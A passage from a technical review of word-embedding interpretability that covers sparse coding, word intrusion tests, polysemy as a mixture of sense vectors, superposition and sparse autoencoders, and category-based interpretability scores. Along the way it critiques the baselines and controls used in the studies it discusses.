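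The third term, the sum of the squared entries of D, keeps the atoms from growing. Without it, one could repeatedly double every atom and halve every code, halving the penalty each time without changing the rebuilt vectors. Faruqui and colleagues set τ to 0.00001, which kept the atoms close to length 1.

Because both D and the codes are unknown, the problem isn't convex, and a search may stop at a solution that isn't the best. Ordinary gradient steps also rarely make a coefficient exactly zero, so the program tracks each coefficient's average gradient and sets the coefficient to zero whenever that average is no larger than λ.

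In a second version, the codes can't be negative. (The printed formula also restricts the dictionary, but the restriction described in the text applies only to the codes.) Each axis then has only one end to interpret, because a word can't have a negative amount of a property. A third version uses only zeros and ones, like the yes-or-no features that linguists write by hand. Finding the best binary codes is intractable, since 100,000 words and 1,000 axes give 100 million unknowns. Faruqui and colleagues instead computed the non-negative codes and replaced every non-zero value with 1.

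They tried four embeddings: GloVe, skip-gram, one from a network that also used document-level context, and one that combined text in several languages. The scores below are averages over seven tasks: word similarity, sentiment, question type, three pairs of newsgroups, and grouping words in noun phrases. The numbers of non-zero values were calculated from the published percentages of zeros.

| Embedding | Axes | Non-zero values per word | Dense | Sparse | Binary |
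|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 → 3,000 | about 270 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Skip-gram | 300 → 3,000 | about 240 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Document context | 50 → 500 | about 10 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | 48 → 960 | about 67 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

On average, the sparse codes gained 4.2 points and the binary ones 4.8. The sparse codes did better on every classification task with every embedding. On word similarity, they did slightly worse for two of the four embeddings, with skip-gram's correlation falling from 43.6 to 41.7 on a scale of 100.

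The extra axes probably explain much of the gain. The classifier was linear, but the step from dense vector to sparse code is nonlinear, so the longer code lets the classifier draw boundaries that it couldn't draw before. Consistent with this explanation, the two shortest embeddings gained the most, performance with GloVe rose until the code was ten times as long as the original vector, and two simpler ways of making vectors sparse without lengthening them lowered the average. The gain is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the axes match meanings.

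The table also weakens the claim that each word needs only a few axes. After the transformation, a word's GloVe vector has about 270 non-zero values, nearly as many as its original 300. A reader can look at the largest few, but these describe the word only partly.

### People reading the axes

Faruqui and colleagues used a word intrusion test to measure how readable the axes were. They took the 25 axes with the highest variance from each of the four embeddings, before and after the transformation, which gave 100 questions for the dense vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. Each question showed four top words of an axis and one intruder, so a random guess would find the intruder one time in five. The intruder came from the bottom half of that axis but ranked in the top 10 percent on some other axis. For one sparse axis, the top words were *naval, industrial, technological, marine* and the intruder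 was *identity*.

Three judges found 57 percent of the intruders on the dense axes and 71 percent on the sparse ones. Each judge did better on the sparse axes, by 10, 17 and 16 points. Agreement between judges rose from 70 to 77 percent, and Fleiss' κ, which corrects agreement for chance, rose from 0.40 to 0.45. (The text of the paper describes the rise from 57 to 71 as agreement, but the table shows that it is accuracy.)

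The difference is probably real, but the test covers only 25 axes from each. That is half of the axes in the 50-dimensional embedding but less than one percent of the 3,000 in the sparse GloVe codes, so the score is weak evidence about the rest.

Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, chose axes at random instead and found a much larger gap. On 300-dimensional fastText vectors, crowd workers found 31 percent of the intruders for the dense axes and 77 percent for axes from the method of Faruqui and colleagues. Templeton's own method uses 3,000 existing word vectors as axes, so each axis has a word as its label. Workers found 80 percent of the intruders for these axes, or 84 percent when they saw the label. The method's description of *carbon* begins with 0.79 times *nitrogen* and includes smaller amounts of *fossil*, *wood*, *atoms* and *greenhouse*. A label can still mislead. For example,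 the *shall* axis is about formal, archaic language, since its top words are *henceforth*, *herein*, *hereafter*, *thereof* and *hereby*.

A non-negative sparse method from 2012 made an even larger gain, raising the score on an intrusion test from 46 to 92 percent, according to *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025). *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2020) also reports far more interpretable axes with no loss in later tasks, although the researchers scored the axes against lists of medical categories because they couldn't find enough experts for an intrusion test. In all these studies, sparse codes were easier to read than the embedding's original axes. But those axes are arbitrary, which makes them a weak baseline, and a comparison with rotated axes is a harder test.

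### Several senses in one vector

Why should a word vector be a sum of a few parts at all? Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, give an explanation for words with several senses. *Tie* can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Imagine that someone labels every *tie* in the training text by its sense and trains a separate vector for each label, keeping all other vectors fixed. Arora and colleagues argue that the ordinary vector is then close to a weighted sum:

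v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie₁) + α₂ v(tie₂) + α₃ v(tie₃)

Each weight is the share of occurrences with that sense. The argument assumes that a text drifts between topics, that each topic is a vector *c*, and that the probability of a word *w* is proportional to exp(c · v(w)). It then has three steps:

1. Under this model, one obtains a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it, over all its occurrences, and applying a linear map that is the same for every word.
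2. If 70 percent of the occurrences of *tie* are about clothing, 70 percent of the surrounding passages are too. The overall average is therefore 0.7 times the average for clothing plus 0.3 times the average for the other senses.
3. A linear map preserves weighted sums, so the vector of *tie* is the same mixture of the sense vectors.

An experiment supported the first step. Arora and colleagues fitted the linear map on two-thirds of the vocabulary and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the rest. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with about 0.58 without the map.

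To test the weighted sum, they merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words, retrained, and compared the learned vectors with the predicted sums. For GloVe, the average cosine was 0.91 with 10 or 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000, which replaced about 90 percent of the vocabulary. In a second test, they built sense vectors from the definitions and examples in WordNet and measured how close the vectors of real ambiguous words lie to the space spanned by their sense vectors, finding cosines of 0.72 to 0.76. Three random directions in 300 dimensions would give about 0.1, but this baseline is easy to beat because any text about a word's subject should produce a vector close to the word's own.

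The sum alone doesn't reveal the senses, since one can split a vector into parts in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring words to share their parts, so the clothing sense of *tie* should use the same atom as *shirt* and *jacket*. They learned about 2,000 atoms for 300-dimensional vectors trained on 3 billion words of Wikipedia. At that number, dictionaries from different random starts overlapped substantially, which is why they chose it. They discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless. Instead of penalising the size of the codes, they allowed each word at most five non-zero coefficients, as more mostly added noise.

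The nearest words to the five atoms of *tie* show what the method finds:

| Atom | Nearest words |
|---|---|
| 1 | *trousers, blouse, waistcoat* |
| 2 | *season, teams, winning* |
| 3 | *scoreline, goalless, equaliser* |
| 4 | *wires, cables, wiring* |
| 5 | *operatic, soprano, mezzo* |

Atoms 2 and 3 are both about sport, and atom 5 is a mistake. Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often wrong.

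They also devised a test called a police lineup, which uses 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses, each sense represented by eight related words. The method is given one ambiguous word and 20 senses, and has to pick out the senses that belong to the word. On average, 3.5 of them do. When the method picked four, 65 percent of its choices were right, and it found 75 percent of the true senses. Graduate students who weren't native speakers of English performed about as well. Random choices would be right about 18 percent of the time.

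These results support the idea that several senses share one vector more clearly than the idea that each atom is a sense. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their 2,000 atoms are too coarse to represent WordNet's senses, which are far more numerous. In the lineup, they scored each sense by its similarity to the whole word vector as well as to the atoms. Noise can also easily hide rare senses, because a sense that makes up 2 percent of a word's uses contributes only 2 percent of the mixture.

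### Superposition

Neural network researchers later took up the capacity argument under the name *superposition*, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A *feature* here is a property of the input, such as being written in French. Superposition is possible in high-dimensional spaces because directions can be almost perpendicular instead of exactly so. A 300-dimensional space has room for only 300 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with the dimension.

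The simplest example stores two features in one dimension, with feature A as a positive number and feature B as a negative one. If only one is active, ReLU of the number gives A and ReLU of its negative gives B. If both are active, they partly cancel, and the readings are wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this scheme's error becomes negligible as the features become rarer, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Superposition therefore needs both rare features and a non-linear readout.

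Elhage and colleagues showed in their toy models that training can discover such arrangements. They gave a small network inputs with many features, each of which was zero with some probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the features into fewer dimensions with a linear map and then rebuild them with the same map, an offset and a ReLU. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity:

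- When features were always active, the two most important ones got perpendicular directions, and the network dropped the rest.
- When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the four most important ones formed two pairs of opposites.
- At 90 percent, all five formed a pentagon.

When five feature directions form a pentagon, reading along one of them gives 1 for its own feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative offset removes the small positive ones, although it also lowers the correct reading. Without a ReLU, the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later used a toy model with 1,000 features, in which more frequent features tended to be better represented.

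Elhage and colleagues write that superposition can also occur in a word embedding, but their experiments don't demonstrate it there. They chose inputs that consisted of sparse, independent features, and they say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks.

Superposition gives a reason to expect sparse coding to work. Suppose a few features are active at once and must be recovered from their weighted sum. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed for a linear readout that works for every combination grows almost quadratically with the number of active features. With sparse optimisation, it only has to grow in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor. These guarantees assume that the atoms are already known, which isn't true of word embeddings or language models.

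The usual tool for language models is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that computes the code in one step, by applying ReLU to a linear map of the original vector plus an offset, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of atoms. Its objective is almost the same as that of Faruqui and colleagues. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the internal vectors of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms. The many atoms they found included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and transit infrastructure.

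### What the code leaves out

Unlike a rotation, a sparse code loses some information, because it rebuilds the original vector only approximately. Templeton's study of fastText vectors measured how much is lost. The table compares the original vectors with two sets of sparse codes and with the dense vectors rebuilt by adding up the atoms.

| Vectors | Non-zero values | Analogies | Film reviews | Question types |
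|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 88% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| Longer codes | 127 | 50% | 87.5% | 86.2% |
| Rebuilt from longer codes | 300 | 83% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Shorter codes | 20 | 20% | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| Rebuilt from shorter codes | 300 | 33% | 83.0% | 75.8% |

A code with 20 non-zero values is short enough to read in full, but it loses most of the information that solves analogies. The codes classify text better than the vectors rebuilt from them, even though the rebuilt vectors contain nothing that isn't in the codes. This again suggests that good classification comes from the number of axes and can hide a large loss of information. Much larger dictionaries also lose information. Templeton and colleagues reported only that their reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance, with fewer than 300 atoms active at a time.

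This may be acceptable to someone who only wants to interpret an embedding. They can keep the dense vectors for measuring similarity and use the codes to explain them, allowing more non-zero values where accuracy matters.

But low error isn't evidence of correct atoms either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained autoencoders with the right number of atoms. Three common designs explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values, recovered nearly all of them in one setting but only the most frequent in a more varied one. Word embeddings may be easier, since Arora and colleagues allowed only five active atoms in 300 dimensions. Even so, the example in the plane doesn't show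 that training will find a good dictionary, even though one exists.

Readability scores have a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. None of the human tests above included a dictionary of random directions as a control.

### How many atoms?

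A rotation has as many axes as the embedding has dimensions, but researchers have to choose the size of a dictionary. Faruqui and colleagues chose it by performance on a word similarity test, Arora and colleagues by the overlap between runs, and Templeton and colleagues by the computing power available to them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 65 percent of the 34 million atoms never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

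*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that with enough atoms, the best dictionary keeps refining its categories until every separate direction in the data has its own atom. In a word embedding, this would mean one atom per word, so each code would have a single non-zero value and the dictionary would be a copy of the vocabulary. Sparse coding is informative only if words have to share atoms, so the dictionary must be much smaller than the vocabulary.

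*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) offers a partial defence. Its experiments used networks with 64 hidden neurons, a task with a known, limited number of meaningful features, and dictionaries ranging from half to 16 times the number of neurons. As the dictionary grew, the number of features in use levelled off if the penalty on the codes was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. It may therefore be possible to identify the right dictionary size if the data have a fixed number of features and λ is well chosen. According to the paper, however, absolute counts still depend on the settings, and it is doubtful that a language's vocabulary has a fixed number of meanings.

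### Concepts that split

When a dictionary grows, its old atoms often split into narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) discusses an atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split in a larger dictionary into separate atoms for letters, digits and encoded plain text. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation atom that splits into atoms for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

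The penalty on the codes helps explain this. Suppose *cow* lies along a unit animal direction, and *dog* is the sum of that direction and a perpendicular unit dog direction. A dictionary with one atom for each direction gives *dog* the code (1, 1), with a penalty of 2. If we replace the dog atom with one that points straight at *dog*, the penalty falls to 1.41, and the dictionary still rebuilds both words exactly. But *dog* now has a value of zero on the animal axis.

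Researchers call such a gap *absorption*. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), an atom for female names stops responding to *Lily* once another atom specialises in that name. An intrusion test would miss this, because the top words of the animal axis would still be animals even with the dogs missing.

Dorrell proves the general rule that an optimal dictionary never has an atom that is active only when another one is. Splitting is therefore not evidence that a network lacks broad categories, since they would be missing from an optimal dictionary even if the network had them. This answers one objection to superposition, but it also means that a hierarchy such as *animal, dog, poodle* cannot be read directly from the axes.

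The penalty can also have the opposite effect and make categories too broad. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when a single shared atom gives a lower loss than separate atoms for related concepts that are active together, such as kinds of fruit. For *k* active concepts that each differ from the shared direction by an amount α, this happens when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With three concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Whether an axis means *fruit* or *apple* may therefore depend on a value of λ that the researcher chose for other reasons.

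These results describe the best possible dictionary, but training may not reach it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) ran 200 fits on synthetic data with a known dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no fit recovered the whole dictionary or merged features as the theory predicts.

One could defend splitting by comparing dictionaries of different sizes to maps at different scales, since a more detailed map doesn't make a simpler one wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* partly supports this view. It applied a second sparse autoencoder to the atoms of a large dictionary and found that many of them are combinations of parts that resemble the atoms of smaller dictionaries. Dictionaries of every size can then give readable axes, but the original argument was that each concept would have one axis, and the number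 of concepts now depends on the size of the dictionary. *Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the dictionary in an attempt to keep several levels of detail at once.

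## Reading axes through lists of word categories

Densifier and POLAR use labelled words to build new axes. One can also use such words to inspect an embedding's existing axes, by checking which groups of related words get unusual values on each axis. Şenel and colleagues did this for GloVe and turned the results into a score for how readable the axes are, which needs no human judges.

### Why the categories come from people

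Other automatic scores use only the embedding. The distance ratio, for example, compares an intruder's distance from an axis's top words with the distances between those words. Şenel and colleagues object that such a score may not reflect human judgment. Training misses some relations people expect and forms others they don't, so words can lie close together without sharing anything a reader would recognise. An axis with such top words would still score as readable.

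They therefore compiled SEMCAT, a set of 110 categories containing 6,559 words, starting from word lists on an educational website. They removed lists whose words share only a formal property, such as being adverbs or compounds, and a few very specific lists, such as words for the Chinese New Year. A category has 91 words on average, so a typical word belongs to one or two. The words in a category can be related in any way. The art category, for instance, includes *artist*, *brush* and *masterpiece*. HyperLex, an older dataset, has 1,399 categories, but they have only about two words each and are all based on one thing being a kind of another.

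The embedding was a 300-dimensional GloVe table trained on the English Wikipedia, cut to the 50,000 most frequent words.

### Comparing a category with everyone else

An axis helps to identify a category if the category's words average well above all words on it. A high average isn't enough, because the axes have different averages to begin with. On axis 57, the words for jobs average 0.44 and all words average −0.05, so the axis helps to tell jobs from other words. Axis 221 doesn't, even though the jobs average 0.38 on it, because all words average 0.37.

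Comparing averages can miss a difference in spread. On axis 133, the car words and the whole vocabulary have similar averages (−0.08 and −0.04), but the standard deviation is 0.15 for the car words and 0.35 for the whole vocabulary. A word with a large positive or negative value on this axis is therefore unlikely to be about cars.

Şenel and colleagues measure both kinds of difference with the *Bhattacharyya distance*. If the values of both groups follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, it is

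D = ¼ ln(¼ (σₚ²/σᵣ² + σᵣ²/σₚ² + 2)) + ¼ (μₚ − μᵣ)² / (σₚ² + σᵣ²)

where μₚ and σₚ are the mean and standard deviation of the category's words on the axis, and μᵣ and σᵣ are those of the remaining words. The first term compares the spreads. If they are equal, both ratios are 1 and the logarithm is zero. The second term compares the means, relative to the spreads. For the car words on axis 133, the first term is 0.161 and the second is 0.003, so 98 percent of the distance comes from the narrow spread. If both groups had a standard deviation of 0.35 on the two axes in the jobs example, the distance would be about 0.245 on axis 57 and 0.0001 on axis 221. The largest value for any axis and category was 0.63.

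A large distance means that the axis carries information about the category, but the axis may still not be readable. The car words are in the middle of axis 133, so someone reading the words at either end wouldn't find them. A narrow spread may also have little to do with meaning. Words with short vectors have values close to zero on every axis, so a category of such words would stand out on every axis.

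### How widely the categories are spread

The distances between each axis and each category form a table of 300 rows and 110 columns. Most categories, including animals and tools, were spread over many axes, though mathematics depended on a few dominant ones. Axis 2 was mainly about the sciences, but axis 45 combined the sciences with housing and rooms, and axis 6 had weak links to many categories. Şenel and colleagues conclude that GloVe's own axes are hard to interpret.

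They also added up each category's distances over all axes. Metals had the highest total and pirates the lowest, and they attributed the metals' total to the words being few and tightly clustered. However, small categories have inflated totals, because the mean and spread of *n* random words differ by chance from the vocabulary's. By a rough calculation, this adds about 1/(4n) to the distance on every axis. Over 300 axes, this comes to 0.8 for 91 words but 3.75 for 20 words. The study's baseline was a random category of 91 words, so it is too low to compare with the smallest categories.

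A few axes can also dominate for some categories by chance. If the 300 axes are oriented at random and have similar spreads, the difference between a category's average vector and the average vector of all other words will fall unevenly across them. The squared difference on the strongest axis will be roughly nine times the average across axes, and the top 15 axes will hold more than a quarter of the total. A peak is evidence of a special axis only if it is higher than this.

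Şenel and colleagues trained GloVe a second time on the same text from different random starting values. They report nearly identical results apart from the order of the axes, meaning that the number of peaks and the total strengths were similar. This shows that the categories are about equally spread out in both embeddings. But axis 57 of the first embedding may still have no counterpart in the second, because rotating an embedding at random would also leave these overall statistics about the same.

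### Building a table with named columns

The distances can also serve as weights for a new table in which every column is a category:

1. Shift and scale each GloVe axis to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. For each category, divide its 300 distances by their sum, so that no category dominates.
3. Make a weight negative if the category's words average less than the other words on that axis.
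4. A word's value for a category is the weighted sum of its 300 values.

*Soldier* gets high values for the categories jobs, people, pirates and weapons, although SEMCAT doesn't list it in any of them. These associations make sense, so the columns seem to apply to words beyond those that define them.

Şenel and colleagues tested the weights by computing them from 60 percent of each category's words and checking whether the other 40 percent ranked near the top of the correct category's column. As a baseline, they scored every word by its dot product with each category's average vector. The Bhattacharyya weights did better, and 25 of them per category were enough to beat the average vectors with any number of weights. But the baseline was weak because the average vectors still contained the overall mean of each axis. The jobs category, for example, would give axis 221 a weight of 0.38 and axis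 57 a weight of 0.44, although only one of these axes is informative. Subtracting the vocabulary's average first would have made the comparison fairer.

In *Interpreting word embeddings using a distribution agnostic approach employing Hellinger distance*, Ficsor and Berend (2020) repeated the test on a ready-made GloVe embedding and published exact figures. For a category with *n* held-out words, they counted how many appeared among the top *n*, 3*n* or 5*n* words of the category's column.

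| Weights kept per category | Top n | Top 3n | Top 5n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13.2% | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| 300 | 15.6% | 33.2% | 44.3% |

For a category of average size, the top 5n words are about 180 out of 50,000, so a random ranking would place only 0.4 percent of the category's words among them. The columns clearly match their categories, and the figures probably understate how well, since a related word such as *soldier* counts as an error in the weapons column.

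### The interpretability score

The interpretability score applies SEMCAT to any embedding. It imitates what people do in a word intrusion test, which is to look for a group that covers an axis's most extreme words. For axis *i* and a category *j* with nⱼ words:

score = 100 × (category words among the top λnⱼ words of the axis) / nⱼ

The number λ sets how strict the score is, and Şenel and colleagues recommend 5. For a category of 20 words, one then looks at the top 100 words of the axis, and six category words among them give a score of 30. One does the same for the bottom 100 words and keeps the higher score. The axis's score is its highest over all categories, and the embedding's score is the average over its axes.

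The scores below are for λ = 5, with 30 randomly chosen categories and with all 110.

| Embedding | 30 categories | 110 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| GloVe | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Dot products with category averages | 30.3 | 51.5 |
| Columns from Bhattacharyya weights | 38.9 | 71.3 |

The last two rows are high partly by construction, since the score rewards these columns for ranking highly the same words that defined them.

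Random numbers score 5.1 because each axis's score is the highest of 220 results (110 categories, two ends). For a single category of 91 words and one end, they would average only 0.9. Ficsor and Berend criticise taking the maximum as too optimistic. They instead match each category to the axis with the largest distance and average over categories. GloVe then scores 10.4 and the columns from Bhattacharyya weights score 65.0, so the Bhattacharyya columns still score far higher than GloVe.

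### Training axes to carry thesaurus concepts

If the axes of GloVe are hard to read, one can change the training so that it produces readable ones. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, assign a concept to each of the 300 axes in advance. In GloVe's objective, they then add a new term to the squared error for each pair of words *i* and *j*:

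k (Σ g(wᵢₗ) + Σ g(cⱼₗ))

The first sum runs over every axis *l* whose concept includes word *i*, and the second over every axis whose concept includes word *j*. The function *g* is ½ exp(−2x) for x below 0.5 and 1/(4ex) above it. It equals 3.69 at −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.05 at 2, so it pushes a concept's words towards large positive values and has little effect once they get there. The number k, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the push.

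The concepts come from Roget's Thesaurus, which arranges words in a tree. A program searched the tree from the root down and turned each branch with no more than 452 words into a group. Dropping the smallest groups and a few with rare words left 300, which contain 16,242 of the 287,847 words in the vocabulary. The new term acts directly on less than 0.05 percent of the numbers in the embedding.

Words outside the thesaurus groups moved too. The top words on the warfare axis include *guerrilla*, *insurgency* and *mujahideen*, none of which are in the thesaurus group. Şenel and colleagues explain that the original part of the objective keeps related words together, so when the listed words move, related words move with them. Some of the alignment may also happen without worsening the fit to the text, since different sets of coordinates can fit it equally well and the new term favors the more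 aligned ones.

The method fails on some words with several senses. The training text was all in lower case, so *polish*, which the thesaurus lists under taste, was the same word as *Polish*. This put *warsaw*, *kraków* and *katarzyna* at the top of the taste axis.

Five people then took a word intrusion test with one question for each of the 300 axes in each embedding. Each question asked them to find the intruder among five words, so guessing would give about 60 correct answers. On ordinary GloVe, they got 78 to 97 right, with an average of 85, or 28 percent. On the new embedding, they got 170 to 242 right, with an average of 212, or 71 percent. Five people is a small sample, but each of them did far better on the new embedding.

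The study calculated the automatic score with a more lenient formula, which also gives credit when an axis matches only part of a category. That part must contain at least five words in the first row below and at least ten in the second. The middle columns show results for simpler methods, which make new axes from finished GloVe vectors by taking their dot products with the vectors of 300 random words or with the average vectors of the 300 thesaurus groups.

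| Measure | GloVe | Random words | Thesaurus averages | New training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, at least 5 words | 29.2 | 47.6 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| Score, at least 10 words | 19.2 | 33.8 | 54.0 | 45.9 |
| Meaning-based analogies | 78.9% | 2.8% | 12.4% | 80.0% |
| Word similarity | 0.552 | 0.115 | 0.252 | 0.579 |

By this score, the thesaurus averages are at least as readable as the embedding produced by the new training. The new training has the advantage of keeping the embedding useful for analogies and similarity. It also appeared to raise accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews from 72.6 to 78.3 percent, but another table in the same paper lists 77.3 percent for the original GloVe vectors, which would reduce the gain to one percentage point.

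More surprisingly, axes defined by random words raise the score from 29.2 to 47.6, even though no one chose them for their meaning. The top words on such an axis have the largest dot products with one particular word, so they tend to have something in common. An embedding apparently contains many directions that are easier to read than its coordinate axes, and one can find them without a thesaurus or an optimiser.

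An axis trained this way has a meaning only at its positive end. In *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts*, Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues (2022) assign a second concept to the negative end and apply the idea to skip-gram. They score the two ends separately, again counting parts of categories with at least five words.

| Axes | Number | Positive end | Negative end |
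|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 300 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Skip-gram after parsimax rotation | 300 | 18.6 | 17.7 |
| Sparse codes of Faruqui and colleagues | 1,000 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| POLAR | 500 | 23.9 | 20.8 |
| One concept per axis (GloVe) | 300 | 57.5 | 11.4 |
| Two concepts per axis, weak push | 300 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Two concepts per axis, strong push | 300 | 52.9 | 57.8 |

A strong push damages the embedding. In a variant that reserves one of the 300 axes for gender, accuracy on grammatical analogies fell from 66.6 percent with the weak push to 45.6 percent with the strong one.

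These methods are useful in practice because they give a dense embedding named axes and, with a moderate push, little loss of quality. But the names come from the thesaurus, and the axes are special only because the term added to the training objective depends on individual coordinates, so rotating the embedding would change its value. The readable result therefore isn't evidence that GloVe or skip-gram would have organised words by these concepts on its own.

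### Meanings that aren't on the list

An axis can score well only if its theme is in SEMCAT. In the first score table, the columns built from Bhattacharyya weights are named after the 110 categories, and their score falls from 71.3 to 38.9 when the test uses only 30 of them. The columns are just as readable, but most no longer have their own category in the test, like any axis whose theme SEMCAT lacks. Şenel and colleagues argue that the list is nearly sufficient because GloVe's score rises more and more slowly as they add categories. However, the gains would also shrink if the missing themes were things like formal language or words typical of sports reports, which differ in kind from the themes on an educational website.

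A theme can also be too narrow. An axis about coffee would contain few of the words in a broad food category, and even the more lenient formula requires five. This may be one reason why sparse codes barely improve on skip-gram in the table above, although the judges in Faruqui and colleagues' study found them clearly more readable. Şenel and colleagues state that the score correlates well with human judgment, citing their 2018 study, but the human test in that study covered only two embeddings, ordinary GloVe and the retrained one. The test confirms that the score can detect a large difference, but doesn't show that it ranks similar methods correctly.

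### When the values aren't normal

The Bhattacharyya formula assumes that the values on each axis follow a normal distribution, an assumption the interpretability score doesn't need because it only counts words. In the original study, 255 of the 300 GloVe axes showed no significant departure from a normal distribution in a statistical test, and the other 45 were close to normal. In the ready-made GloVe embedding that Ficsor and Berend used, only 183 axes passed.

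These tests concern the whole vocabulary, but the formula also assumes that each category's values are normally distributed. Suppose the vocabulary has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on some axis, and half of a category's words are at 1 and half at −1. The category has the same mean and standard deviation as the vocabulary, so the formula gives a distance of zero, although none of the category's words are in the middle, where the vocabulary is densest.

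Ficsor and Berend avoid the assumption by estimating the shape of each distribution from the data. They also replace the Bhattacharyya distance with the Hellinger distance, which can't exceed 1. Neither change made much difference for GloVe. Under their version of the score, its columns scored 65.0 with neither change, 65.4 with estimated shapes, and 66.6 with both changes. The assumption is therefore a minor problem for dense embeddings, but it would be a serious one for sparse codes, where most of the values on every axis are exactly zero.

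### A randomly rotated copy as a control

GloVe's score of 12.0 is more than twice the 5.1 for random numbers, but Şenel and colleagues call the two close and conclude that GloVe's axes are hardly interpretable. The comparison doesn't show whether the axes are interpretable, because a table of random numbers lacks both meaningful axes and groups of similar words. Related words that lie close together tend to have similar values on any axis, including one drawn at random.

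The toy embedding of animals and tools shows how large this effect can be. If the three animals and the three tools are the two categories and λ is 1, the original axes score 100. Almost every rotation of them also scores 100, because at least one end of any axis consists of exactly the three animals or the three tools. The exceptions are orientations at which the two groups tie. The score therefore doesn't distinguish the readable axes from the others, although a table of random numbers would usually score much lower.

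A proper control would keep the groups and change only the axes:

1. Draw a random orthogonal matrix and multiply the embedding by it.
2. Compute the interpretability score of the rotated copy.
3. Repeat this many times, and see where the original score falls among the results.

If the original embedding's score is typical of the scores of its rotated copies, its coordinate axes are no more readable than random directions. This is the expected result for GloVe, because its objective doesn't favour any orientation, unless something in the training algorithm does.

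None of these four studies ran this control. The 2018 and 2022 studies again used random embeddings as their baseline, and Ficsor and Berend compared GloVe only with their transformed tables. The closest substitute is the parsimax rotation in the 2022 study, which raised the score at the positive end from 12.8 to 18.6 without changing any distances. The score therefore depends on orientation, and skip-gram's own axes are not the best available. But parsimax searches for a good orientation, so we can't tell from its result what a random one would score. The values on GloVe's axes are nearly normally distributed, which also suggests that these axes resemble random directions, which mix many meanings.

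Work on language models has had similar gaps. Earlier research found that the vectors for categories such as kinds of animals form simplices, which are higher-dimensional versions of triangles. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* repeats the analysis with groups of unrelated words and also finds simplices. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings, common automatic scores for sparse autoencoders did not indicate whether the underlying language model had been trained.

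The control would also help interpret the human test of the thesaurus axes. Retraining aligned the axes with concepts, but it also drew the words of each concept closer together, and either change could make intruders easier to find. Randomly rotating the retrained embedding would undo the alignment but keep the tighter groups. If people still found clearly more than 28 percent of the intruders, the tighter groups would explain part of the improvement to 71 percent.

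## Whether rotation or expansion gives more readable axes

In tests by Faruqui and colleagues and by Templeton, people found sparse codes much easier to read than dense embeddings, but neither test included a rotated embedding. Park and colleagues used an automatic score instead of human readers to compare the original axes, rotated axes and sparse codes of the same embeddings, and the sparse codes scored worst.

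### The experiment of Park, Bak and Oh

They trained skip-gram and GloVe on the English Wikipedia, which had 5.3 million articles and about 1.7 billion running words. After dropping words that occurred fewer than 50 times, they had two tables of 306,491 words, with 300 numbers per word. They rotated each table in eight ways, using quartimax, varimax, parsimax and factor parsimony, each with orthogonal and oblique axes. They also turned each table into sparse codes with 3,000 axes using Faruqui and colleagues' method, with and without requiring nonnegative values.

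This gave 17,400 axes in total, far too many for a word intrusion test with people. Park and colleagues therefore used the *distance ratio*, a modified version of an earlier automatic score. For each axis, they took the five highest-scoring words and chose an intruder by the same rule as Faruqui and colleagues, so that it scored low on that axis but high on another. The distance between two words is 1 minus their cosine, and the ratio is

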